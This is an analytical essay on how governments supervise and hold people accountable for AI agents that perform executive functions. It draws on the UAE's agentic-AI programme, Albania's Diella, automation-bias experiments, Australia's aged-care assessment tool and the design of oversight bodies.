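# Supervising AI systems that exercise executive functions in government

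## Executive functions, AI agents and accountability

A government deals with people mostly through its executive branch, the ministries, agencies and local offices that pay pensions, license restaurants, buy hospital beds, audit tax returns and collect fines. These tasks are executive functions, meaning that they carry out law and policy. Legislatures make the law and courts settle disputes about it, while the executive applies it to everyone, case by case. Officials have used computers for this work for decades. Some governments now also give parts of it to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take a series of actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. These systems need supervision, and someone has to be accountable for what they do.

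Nearly all governments in the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, have adopted AI in some form, according to *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026). The group's members, who come from several governments but write in their own name, see a recent shift from tools that answer questions and support decisions to systems that act. They think the public could gain a good deal from the shift, but that the capabilities are growing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

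### Rules, discretion and coercion

Executive functions differ in how much choice they leave to the official and in what they do to the citizen. Applying a fixed rule leaves no choice. For example, a woman who has reached pension age and paid contributions for the required number of years gets a pension set by a formula. Exercising discretion means choosing among several lawful outcomes. An official who decides whether a struggling firm may pay its tax debt in instalments has to weigh the firm's prospects against the risk of losing the money, and two competent officials may well disagree. Using coercive power means imposing something on people against their will, as when an inspector shuts a restaurant kitchen.

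These categories overlap. An inspector who can either shut a kitchen today or give the owner a week exercises both coercive power and discretion, whereas a fixed speeding fine is coercive but involves no discretion.

The differences matter because they affect how easily mistakes can be found and corrected. Anyone with the file can recalculate a pension, so a single error is easy to prove. But a rule that programmers have coded wrongly repeats the same error for everyone it applies to, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated programme for recovering welfare debts that involved no AI agent. A discretionary decision, such as one about instalments, has no single correct answer to check it against, so a supervisor who doubts it has to examine the reasons for it. If the software gives none, or gives reasons that had no part in the result, there is little to examine. Coercive decisions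 can do harm before anyone corrects them. A restaurant that stays shut for three weeks loses customers even if the inspector later withdraws the order.

### Software that advises, software that decides, and agents

Software can take part in any of these functions to very different degrees. At the low end, it advises and people still make the decisions. In September 2026 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled a "Cabinet AI Advisor", a set of 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and draft laws, compare them with past Cabinet decisions and give ministers recommendations, as The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) reported.

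Other software issues the decision itself. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the civil society group European Movement Albania, describes an example from the country's procurement law. Amendments made in 2024 allow the authorities to use AI in the electronic complaints system to freeze or unfreeze a tender, depending on the response to a complaint. The AI's output has legal effect, but people run the rest of the procedure.

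An AI agent carries out the whole procedure. The OECD working group describes agentic systems as several co-ordinated agents that break down a task, use other tools and systems, and pursue a goal over a long period with little human supervision; a person sets the goal and boundaries but does not direct each step. The UAE's guide for designing public services, summarised in Khaleej Times' *UAE launches unified guide for designing government services powered by Agentic AI* (2026), follows this pattern closely. The citizen states a request, and the assistant works out the steps, takes them, deals with the authorities involved and handles exceptions. The guide also provides for the citizen's approval before any action, handover to an employee in unusual cases, and a chance to object or make corrections. These protections are useful, but they suit services that people request rather than actions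 the state initiates, such as tax audits. An applicant who approves a step also has not checked whether the state's eventual decision is lawful.

Housing benefit cases illustrate how advisory software, decision-making software and agents differ. Advisory software marks a file as "probably no longer eligible" and leaves the decision to a clerk. Decision-making software sends the letter ending the benefit. An agent might notice a change in the tenant's income, request documents, recalculate the entitlement, stop the payment, open a claim for past overpayments with another office and reply to the tenant's complaint. A person who first reviews the case at that point finds half a dozen linked actions. The Week's *Human-centric AI* (2026), an article on the UAE's plans and their possible lessons for India, lists among the risks the difficulty of working out who is accountable when an agent acts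 across several systems.

The borders are less firm in practice than on paper, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An AI system that nobody contradicts is making the decisions, even if its formal role is only to advise.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Much of the later literature has adopted this definition, which is narrower than the everyday use of "accountable" as loose praise for an administration that is open and fair.

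For example, the head of a tax agency (the actor) appears before a parliamentary committee (the forum). She explains why the agency wrongly audited four thousand small firms, the members question her, the committee finds that she ignored warnings, and the minister dismisses her. A court, an audit office or an ombudsman can also be the forum. The definition is useful because one can check a real arrangement against it part by part and see what is missing. An agency that publishes an annual report which nobody may question has given an explanation but is still not accountable in this sense. Under Bovens's definition, punishment must be possible but need not follow every time.

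Can an AI system be the actor? The argument that it cannot runs as follows.

1. The actor must be able to owe an explanation. Law and politics put duties of this kind on people and on organisations such as ministries and companies. Software has no such standing.
2. The actor must be able to answer for the choices that matter. A system can produce a log, and it can produce text about its own output. The forum will also want to know why the agency bought this system, who set the threshold, and why it kept running after the complaints came in. People made those choices.
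3. The consequences must fall on the actor. Dismissal, a fine or public censure each take something away from someone. Software has no salary or career to lose, and engineers who switch it off or retrain it are repairing a tool, at the expense of the office that runs it.

If these premises hold, a person or an office has to take the actor's place for everything the system does.

Like AI systems, ministries and companies are not people, but parliaments and courts routinely hold them to account. They can do so because organisations act through people who can appear before the forum, and because organisations have budgets and licences to lose. A legislature could grant an AI system legal personality and a fund from which to pay damages. Somebody would still have to provide the money and speak for the system at the hearing, and the forum would soon seek answers from whoever did so.

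A better objection to the third premise is that, if consequences are meant to improve future conduct, retraining a model may well do this more reliably than reprimanding an official. That seems right as far as learning goes, but accountability has other purposes. Someone has to decide that the result was an error and order the retraining, the people who lost money have a claim against someone, and voters cannot remove a model from office. The third premise would weaken further if AI systems came to have interests that a sanction could affect, though the other two premises would still stand.

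Officials who promote the technology tend to accept the conclusion. Abdullah Ali Bin Zayed Al Falasi, who heads the Dubai government's human resources department, said at a forum in June 2026 that AI cannot "assume responsibility for decisions" (Khaleej Times, *Agentic AI reshapes jobs, skills and HR models*, 2026). Accepting it commits them to little, however, because many parliamentary systems already have a rule of ministerial responsibility, under which a minister answers to parliament for what the department does, whoever or whatever did it. A minister can declare herself responsible for a system that neither she nor parliament can inspect, and parliament then has someone to question but gets no useful explanation.

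### Supervision, control and accountability

Control means setting a system's goal and limits, supervision means watching the system and correcting it, and accountability means answering afterwards for what it did. Writers on AI policy often call all three "oversight", which makes it hard to see which of them a given arrangement lacks.

Suppose a welfare ministry runs an agent that checks household incomes and stops payments to people who no longer qualify. A senior official exercises control by setting rules before the agent starts. It may stop housing payments, may not change disability payments, and must pass every case involving children to a caseworker. Supervision takes place while the agent runs. A supervising body (any group of people whose job is to oversee such a system) reads its logs and a sample of its cases. In March the body notices that stopped payments in one city have tripled.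 It finds that the agent misreads a new type of payslip, halts the agent in that city and gets the money restored. Supervision depends on a suspension power, which is the legal authority and the technical means to stop the system. Accountability follows in June, when the minister explains to a parliamentary committee why the ministry never tested the agent on the new payslips, and the committee decides whether to censure her.

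The three roles are often held by different people. A contractor who adjusts the model has considerable control but may never face a committee, and the minister who does face it may never have seen a log. Combining the roles creates another problem, because a supervisor who also sets the agent's goals is checking its own instructions. Strengthening one role also doesn't make up for the lack of another. Nobody had foreseen the payslip, so tight limits written in advance would not have caught the error.

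Ministers on a panel in Dubai in October 2026 differed in emphasis. Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, argued for control. He wanted safeguards in the code and standards that define which decisions an agent may take without a human, according to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services*. The Emirati minister Omar Al Olama, whose government has the largest programme to supervise, spoke mostly about supervision.

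### The United Arab Emirates: half of federal services in two years

On 23 April 2026 the UAE's Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the federal government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making". In the official text, *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), published by the state news agency WAM, he also describes AI models that can carry out a series of actions "without human intervention". The government's stated reasons were lower operating costs, higher productivity and faster services. It also wants to be the first in the world to do this on a large scale.

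Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce driving it. In May the Cabinet added a team in every ministry and federal entity, led by the minister or head of the entity. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026), these teams set the targets and indicators for evaluating the transformation. The same people therefore introduce the agents and choose how to measure success.

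The April text establishes upward accountability in Bovens's sense, with ministers and directors general as the actors and the country's leadership as the forum. They are judged on their ability to adopt the change, speed in implementing the new standards, understanding of the technology and mastery of AI tools. The criteria do not include wrong decisions about citizens, so a minister who halts a faulty agent for three months might be right to do so and still receive a poor assessment.

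The agents' work so far looks more modest than the announcement. The government launched four of them on 20 May. Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects, key features* (2026) describes one that supports procurement teams, one for tax auditing that improves data verification and review, a customer service agent that finds information for staff, and a technical support agent that manages IT services. Only the technical support agent appears to run largely by itself. Nothing in these descriptions shows an agent awarding a contract or assessing a tax bill alone.

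More than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on 9 August that covered "task classification frameworks", under the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). The longer Arabic version of the statement, in Al Bayan's *"مسار العمل الحكومي الاستراتيجي" يعزز جاهزية تفعيل الذكاء الاصطناعي المساعد* (2026), specifies that the officials discussed how to list and classify the strategic tasks of federal entities, such as planning, foresight and policy drafting, and which of them to develop first. Neither version contains a criterion for deciding which tasks an agent may carry out alone, or a list of tasks that must stay with people.

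Critics have noted this gap. Le Fil IA's *L'IA à base d'agents dans l'administration entre dans le dur* (2026), a French summary of an AI News article, points to the tension between the promise of action without human intervention and the principle that humans lead. Until the classification is published, it also remains unclear who is liable when an error harms a citizen. The summary adds that no government has published a reliable method for separating tasks a system may execute from those on which it may only make recommendations. This sweeping claim is hard to verify, but it is consistent with the Emirati statements of August.

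Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, has since given an outline. At the October panel he said that the government had mapped all its services. It found some tolerance for AI in about 70 per cent of them, but judged the risk of a mistake too high in the remaining 30 per cent, so "we're not even looking at them". The government is therefore weighing the harm that a wrong decision could do against a tolerance it sets itself, and citizens cannot tell from his remarks which services fall on which side. He also described a "control tower" to which every federal agent must connect. It logs each agent's actions and reasoning, and both humans and AI systems continuously audit the logs to check that agents stay within their authority. As described, this is real supervision and more than most governments have announced, but the only evidence for it so far is the minister's description.

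It is also uncertain how much autonomy the 50 per cent involves. In April the government aimed for "autonomous" models. The UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), on its web portal, still describes systems that will "make decisions and carry out authorised tasks" by 2028. But the strategy that the Cabinet approved on 25 November aims for models "supported by" agentic AI across half of operations, services and procedures, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). Some of this difference may come from translation, since the government's Arabic term for agentic AI literally means "assisting artificial intelligence", but the difference is still large. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the finance company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly in *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government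 operations* that half is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones. He considered fully autonomous decisions in complex areas to be constrained by problems of trust, governance and accountability.

The November strategy also aims to train 80,000 employees, cut the time government operations take by at least 50 per cent, and improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90 per cent. The last target would interest a supervisor most, but it means little without a published baseline. In March 2027, a "concierge" agent called Mira is to open to the public, who will use it to access federal services in their own words. The supervisors named in the official statements, from Sheikh Mansour down to the teams in each ministry, all belong to the executive.

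### Albania: a minister made of software

Albania, by contrast, has given an AI system a grand title but, as far as anyone can show, has delegated very little to it. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system with the face of a well-known actress, as the member of his new cabinet in charge of public tenders. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's public services portal. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with Microsoft, according to the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault's note *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025).

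Rama said he appointed Diella because of corruption, which is an obstacle to Albania's accession to the European Union. Prosecutors have charged 30 former high officials in corruption cases and secured ten convictions, according to Brojka. Rama promised that tenders would now be entirely free of corruption because Diella needs no pay, has no personal interests and "has no cousins, because cousins are a big issue in Albania" (Arab News, *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister*, 2025).

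The argument has some force against one kind of corruption, in which an official favours a relative when scoring bids. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed thought AI could limit outside influence on evaluations, for instance by replacing vague grades with numerical ones. But the people who write the specifications, choose the training data and set the filters can still favour their relatives. If past tenders went to favoured firms, Brojka notes, a model that learns from them will favour the same firms and make the result look legitimate. The political scientist Lutfi Dervishi made the same point to Arab News, which also quoted the digital expert Erjon Curraj as saying that the system might make simpler mistakes, such as misreading a document, wrongly flagging a supplier or missing signs of collusion.

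The government called Diella, a piece of software, a minister, but a decree of September 2025 gives Rama himself "responsibility for the creation and operation" of the virtual ministry. This partly answers an objection that Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a French computer scientist and philosopher, raised in the same article, that accountability disappears once a machine takes public decisions. It does not address his other worry, that people will treat the machine's answer as the right one and stop deliberating. It also does not help a parliament ask good questions, and Dervishi complained at the time that there was no information about how Diella works.

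Accounts of Diella's role in procurement conflict. McCarthy Tétrault, relying on a report in *Time* magazine, lists four intended tasks: helping to draft the terms of reference, specifying who is eligible, setting price limits and verifying that the documents are complete. A human expert would review the recommendation at each stage before it becomes official, which would make Diella an adviser. Brojka, writing five months later, understands that AKSHI will procure a different AI system for tenders, and she calls the announcement political communication bordering on public relations. Her account rests on closer work with the Albanian institutions, though AKSHI had not answered her questions when she published. Neither account supports the popular claim that an AI minister awards Albania's public contracts.

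Supervision is the weakest part of the arrangement. The decree makes the Prime Minister responsible, and under the plan McCarthy Tétrault describes, human experts would check individual recommendations. The procurement law, as amended in 2024, allows AI in drafting requests for proposals, electronic auctions, complaint handling and contract monitoring. Brojka found nothing in the amendments on how the authorities will monitor such a system or which institution is liable when it goes wrong.

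Parliament, the obvious forum for questioning the government about Diella, is getting AI assistants from the same source. Rama announced in October 2025 that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", assistants for his Socialist Party's members of parliament. They would brief members on sessions they missed and suggest responses in debate. Members who rely on them to question the government would be taking advice from systems related to the one they are supposed to ask about.

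The opposition leader Sali Berisha asked in parliament, "Who will control Diella?" In September 2025, the opposition also took the question of who would be accountable for the system's decisions to the Constitutional Court. It is unconfirmed whether the Court has ruled, and neither McCarthy Tétrault (December 2025) nor Brojka (May 2026) mentions a decision.

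## Why reviewing individual decisions is not enough

Governments usually answer Berisha's question by having a person review the system's outputs at the end of the process, accepting, changing or rejecting them one at a time. The plan for Diella includes this kind of review, and the UAE's design guide includes it for unusual cases.

Rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms are common. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word. Green objects that the people who wrote these policies took it for granted that reviewers can provide effective oversight.

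The argument for supervising whole systems instead comes mostly from his article and a later essay by Santoro, a professor of management, *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026). That argument has three premises.

1. People are poor at telling a machine's correct outputs from its wrong ones.
2. Automated decisions are so many and so fast that nobody has time to review each one properly.
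3. People make the most important choices, about objectives, data and permissions, before the first case arrives. Someone who reviews a single case can neither see these choices nor change them.

Supervision has to cover the system as a whole and the decision to use it, because even a perfect reviewer with unlimited time could not change the objective that the agency gave the system. Better training might improve reviewers, and a government could in theory hire enough of them, but neither would remove this limit.

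### How well people review machines

Psychologists have documented automation bias for decades. People with this bias fail to act because a machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. In Green's examples from policing, London officers using live facial recognition believed its matches were correct three times as often as they were, and Detroit police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. Training reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and explaining the machine's output sometimes leads people to trust wrong advice more.

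Many officials do overrule the software, however. American judges regularly depart from software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. They often detain people whom the software recommends releasing, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Overriding the software helps only when its output is wrong.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted the other evidence. The researchers told some of them that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. A second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic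 background. People were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce it, perhaps because a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination.

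In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a different test, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game about repaying borrowed money. They then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" model used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. Next, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose between two applicants twelve times. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair model and 477 from the generic one. Those with advice could see how much weight the model gave to each characteristic. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them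 to discriminate.

People can distrust a system and still absorb its bias. The professionals followed both models equally, and not very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. The study describes this as algorithm aversion, since most participants would have earned more by always following the advice. Yet the models' weak influence still changed the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, those advised by the fair model showed no such preference, and those advised by the generic model discriminated against women.

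In the experiment, participants' pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, so they had no financial reason to look for discrimination. In follow-up interviews, professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Reviewers whose job is to find discrimination might do better.

This evidence supports the claim that people are poor at separating right outputs from wrong ones more strongly than it supports the popular picture of officials who accept everything. Competent review is also possible in some settings. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare staff overrode many errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect.

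None of these experiments involved an AI agent, and more capable systems could make the reviewer's job harder. Green notes that an agency buys a system because it outperforms the staff at some task, and then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes. A reviewer also gets little practice recognising mistakes if only one file in a thousand contains one.

### A million decisions a month

Suppose a benefits agency's system makes one million decisions a month, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing every decision would take about 167,000 hours a month, or more than 1,100 reviewers working 150 hours each. That is quite possibly more people than the system replaced. With 50 reviewers, the agency could spend only 27 seconds on each file, which is hardly long enough to check an income calculation.

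Ten minutes per case is an assumption, and a simple pension case might take one minute to review. Even then, the agency would need about 110 people who did nothing but review cases. An AI agent would require more reviewers, because each case may contain several linked actions to check.

If people review only the unusual cases, someone has to define "unusual" in advance, and reviewers never see a wrong decision that the system classifies as ordinary. Other AI systems could review the remaining cases, but someone would have to check those systems too.

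### Choices made before the first case

Santoro uses "oversight fallacy" to mean attaching accountability to visible outcomes when the real discretion lies in the design. He illustrates it with an imaginary city that buys a platform to coordinate traffic, energy, sanitation, policing and budgets. Encouraged by early gains, the city lets the platform set its own intermediate objectives. Investment drifts towards neighbourhoods that already perform well. Police patrols go where most incidents are recorded, the extra patrols record more incidents, and the system's predictions seem to come true. No single decision is clearly wrong, and no official can fully explain the overall result.

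The city is invented, so the example shows only that this could happen, but it helps to separate two kinds of mistake that an official cannot correct by approving patrol schedules one by one. Some are administrative, such as poor calibration or badly chosen data, and a competent technician can fix them. Others are political, as when nobody with a mandate decided how much fairness between neighbourhoods the city would give up for efficiency.

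Santoro's remedy is a set of "guardrails", limits the government builds in before the system starts work. They cover what the system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and what should trigger retraining or a shutdown. He goes too far in treating audits and reports as arriving too late to matter. The city's patrols were being directed by records that earlier patrols had produced, and the city could discover this only by studying results over time. A threshold for shutting the system down is also useless unless someone measures the system's performance.

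Green focuses on the decision to adopt the system. Under his proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions publishes a written justification and waits until the public or a democratically accountable body approves it. The agency must show that the use violates no fundamental right, that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, and that rigorous tests support the algorithm's accuracy and fairness. If the plan relies on human reviewers, the agency must also test them, first in laboratory experiments with ordinary people and then with practitioners. After adoption, the agency monitors how officials use the system, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

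Green judges whether an algorithm suits a decision by how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A well-tested system could calculate pensions largely by itself, but an untested one should have no part in deciding whether a struggling firm may pay its tax debt in instalments. When the two considerations conflict, as when a reliable system is proposed for a highly discretionary decision, he would leave the decision to people unless research shows that the algorithm improves it.

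This procedure would also assign blame more accurately. After the wrongful arrest in Detroit, the companies behind the facial recognition system and later the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A forum that had his written justification for using the system could question him about that choice. A rule that makes the investigator responsible for the final check lets him blame the investigator instead.

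### Time, information and authority

Defenders of individual review can reply that reviewers fail because of the conditions agencies make them work in. A caseworker with 27 seconds per file, no access to the underlying documents and a manager who dislikes delays will approve nearly everything. With enough time, the right information and real authority to disagree, the same caseworker might review decisions well.

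Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act rests on similar reasoning. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 adds that the organisation using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

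The duty to watch for malfunctions and the power to stop the system already go beyond reviewing individual decisions. The Act deals with information and authority in some detail, but neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires anyone to show, before a system goes into use, that its overseers catch errors. Green criticised the draft Act for not requiring such evidence.

The Joint Research Centre's experiment partly tests this approach. Its participants had information, a warning and the freedom to disagree, yet the generic model still skewed their choices. They lacked training, feedback and a reason to care about the bias. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), therefore recommends clear guidelines on when to override, data for reviewers on their own performance, and continuous monitoring of outcomes.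 Green sees some promise in having reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. That seems sensible, but reviewers would do much of the work twice, and a government that automates to save time may not want that.

Article 14 is even harder to apply to AI agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the Act's oversight duties a poor fit for systems designed to operate largely without people. They add that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, and that many agents may fall outside the high-risk category. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type of system, so they have not yet been tested in practice.

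Individual review also has a justification that does not depend on error rates. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has linked human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions. A woman who loses her benefit may reasonably want to explain her circumstances to a person, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine. This is a good reason to keep individual review, but it doesn't make individual review an adequate check on the system.

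### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

The Australian government wanted consistent funding decisions for thousands of aged care applicants and, against expert advice, removed assessors' power to override the algorithm that makes them. The algorithm is part of the Integrated Assessment Tool, which is not an AI agent and which became mandatory in November 2025 for older people seeking publicly funded care at home. An assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in a structured digital form, and the algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, worth from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. An error of one level can mean a difference of A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

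Consistency is worth pursuing, given how American judges have used their discretion. But applying a rule consistently does not make its scores accurate. Experts had used people's answers to estimate what support they would need, and no public evidence shows that anyone compared those estimates with the care people later needed.

Some people whose health had deteriorated sought a reassessment and received less support. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. That number cannot be converted into an error rate, because applicants often do not know why the tool scored them as it did, and some of those with a wrong score will be too ill or too tired to appeal.

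The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published his findings on 26 October 2026. He called the department's implementation "unreasonable" and considered many of the tool's outcomes inappropriate. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, he wrote that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays The Guardian's coverage, lists further failings. The department had given no meaningful public explanation of how the algorithm turns answers into a result. The trials and consultations it cited concerned earlier versions of the tool. The department also had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications.

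One of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that assessors can override the algorithm. The Senate had already passed a bill to do this, which was still waiting for the lower house when iTnews reported on it. A Senate committee called for the same change in late November (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The government has promised an independent review in the first half of 2027. It also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*). In July the government proposed letting assessors refer wrong results to the department, but Anderson doubts that this will be enough.

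Defenders of individual review are right that an override would help some applicants at once, because assessors who had met an applicant and judged the result clinically wrong had no way to correct it. But most of Anderson's findings concern faults that no assessor could have fixed in a single case. Overrides would also be more useful if someone collected and studied them. If assessors across the country kept raising the level for people with dementia, for example, the scoring rule would probably be at fault, and correcting it would also help people whose assessors had not intervened.

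### What a random sample can find

A supervising body that cannot read a million files a month can read a random sample of them. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* files contains at least one wrong decision is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an error that affects 1 per cent of cases, a sample of 299 files has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. At ten minutes a file, reading the sample takes about 50 hours, while reading all million files would take about 167,000.

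An error that affects 0.1 per cent of cases harms a thousand people every month, but the same sample has only about a 26 per cent chance of including an affected case. A serious supervisor could still raise that chance to 95 per cent by reviewing 2,995 files, which would take about 500 hours.

Reviewers can find no errors in a sample even when the system makes many. If they find nothing wrong in 299 files, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, which could still mean nearly 10,000 wrong decisions a month. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. Sampling gives them more time for each file, but it doesn't make them better at recognising errors. If they notice only half, their chance of finding an error that affects 1 per cent of cases falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

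Errors often occur in clusters, which can help a supervisor find them. Suppose an agent misreads a new type of payslip that 2,000 claimants use, and gets half of their cases wrong. These thousand errors make up 0.1 per cent of all decisions, so a general sample of 299 will probably miss them. Five files drawn at random from those 2,000 cases would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one error. The difficulty is knowing where to look, but complaints, overrides and sudden changes in the figures can help.

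Reviewing individual decisions would miss some faults however large the sample. If reviewers judge decisions by the agency's own rule and the rule is wrong, every decision that follows it will pass. Most decisions in Santoro's imaginary city would pass for this reason. In discretionary cases, the measured error rate also depends partly on who reviews them. A list of decisions also leaves out people the system never considered, such as the owner of a dangerous kitchen that an agent never selected for inspection. To find these faults, a supervisor must be able to examine the objectives, the data and the overall pattern of results, and to question the people who chose the objectives and data.

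### Functions that should stay with people

Some critics think certain functions should not be given to machines, however good the supervision. Opponents of police facial recognition and crime-prediction software argue that greater accuracy would not make these uses acceptable, because the surveillance itself is unjust. Green accepts such "red lines" and warns that effective human oversight could make things worse in these cases, by making it harder to argue that the agency should never have adopted the system.

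Another argument for prohibition concerns decisions that require discretion. For example, a current Australian bill on disability support would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which it defines to include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind. According to iTnews, Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objects that the minister could then automate decisions that ordinarily rely on human judgement, and that people would find it harder to have those decisions reviewed.

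Leaving a function to human officials has drawbacks too. They can be slow, inconsistent and prejudiced, and Green himself cites evidence that algorithms make some predictions more accurately and fairly than public servants do. A ban must also be enforced, and only someone who examines how the staff work would notice if supposedly advisory software were making the decisions.

For these reasons Green rejects both a general ban and full autonomy, and first asks whether a proposed use should be prohibited. The remaining disagreement is about who decides which uses to prohibit and how hard that decision should be to change. The Emirati government set its own limits and can change them, whereas a ban written into law is harder to change. Such a ban is easiest to justify for decisions that combine discretion with coercion and do lasting harm, such as taking a child away from its parents, because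 reviewers have no agreed answer to check a sample against and a later correction cannot restore the lost years. The case for a ban is weak for pensions, because the agency can correct a mistake and repay the money.

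## Boards inside government and commissions outside it

A supervising body needs legal powers, and a position in the state from which to use them, to examine a system's objectives and overall results and to question the people who chose those objectives. Governments mostly choose between two forms. A board works inside the executive, under a minister, a president or the head of an agency. A commission has statutory powers and works outside the department whose systems it oversees. Officials on a board can get a system's logs by asking a colleague, but they answer to the person who bought the system. A commission may never learn that the system exists, but its members do not answer to that person.

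| | Typical board | Typical commission |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Under a minister or agency head, who can overrule it | Under its own statute; the department cannot give it orders |
| Membership | Senior officials who also run the agency | People from outside the department |
| Access to systems and logs | Direct, through the agency's own staff | Only what the statute lets it demand |
| Power to approve | Usually yes | Only if the statute says so |
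| Suspension power | Quick, if the agency head agrees | Needs an explicit legal power and a technical means |
| Power to order redress | Limited to what the agency itself can pay or correct | Often only recommendations |
| Publicity | Publishes what rules or superiors require | Can usually publish without the minister's consent |

Real bodies mix these features. The Irish government has proposed an AI Office, an independent statutory body that would coordinate enforcement of the EU's AI Act. But the minister for enterprise would appoint its chief executive and seven-member board, according to Mondaq's *A Deep Dive Into The Regulation Of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026).

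### Boards in American agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees US federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21. It requires agencies to have a chief AI officer, and larger agencies to also convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or someone of similar rank chairs the board, which includes senior officials from areas such as information technology, data and budgeting. The memorandum replaced one the Biden administration had issued a year earlier, and it kept both the officers and the boards.

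Stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it afterwards, arrange human oversight and give people a way to appeal. The agency must stop using any system that does not meet these minimum practices. However, the chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system by explaining in writing why following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver.

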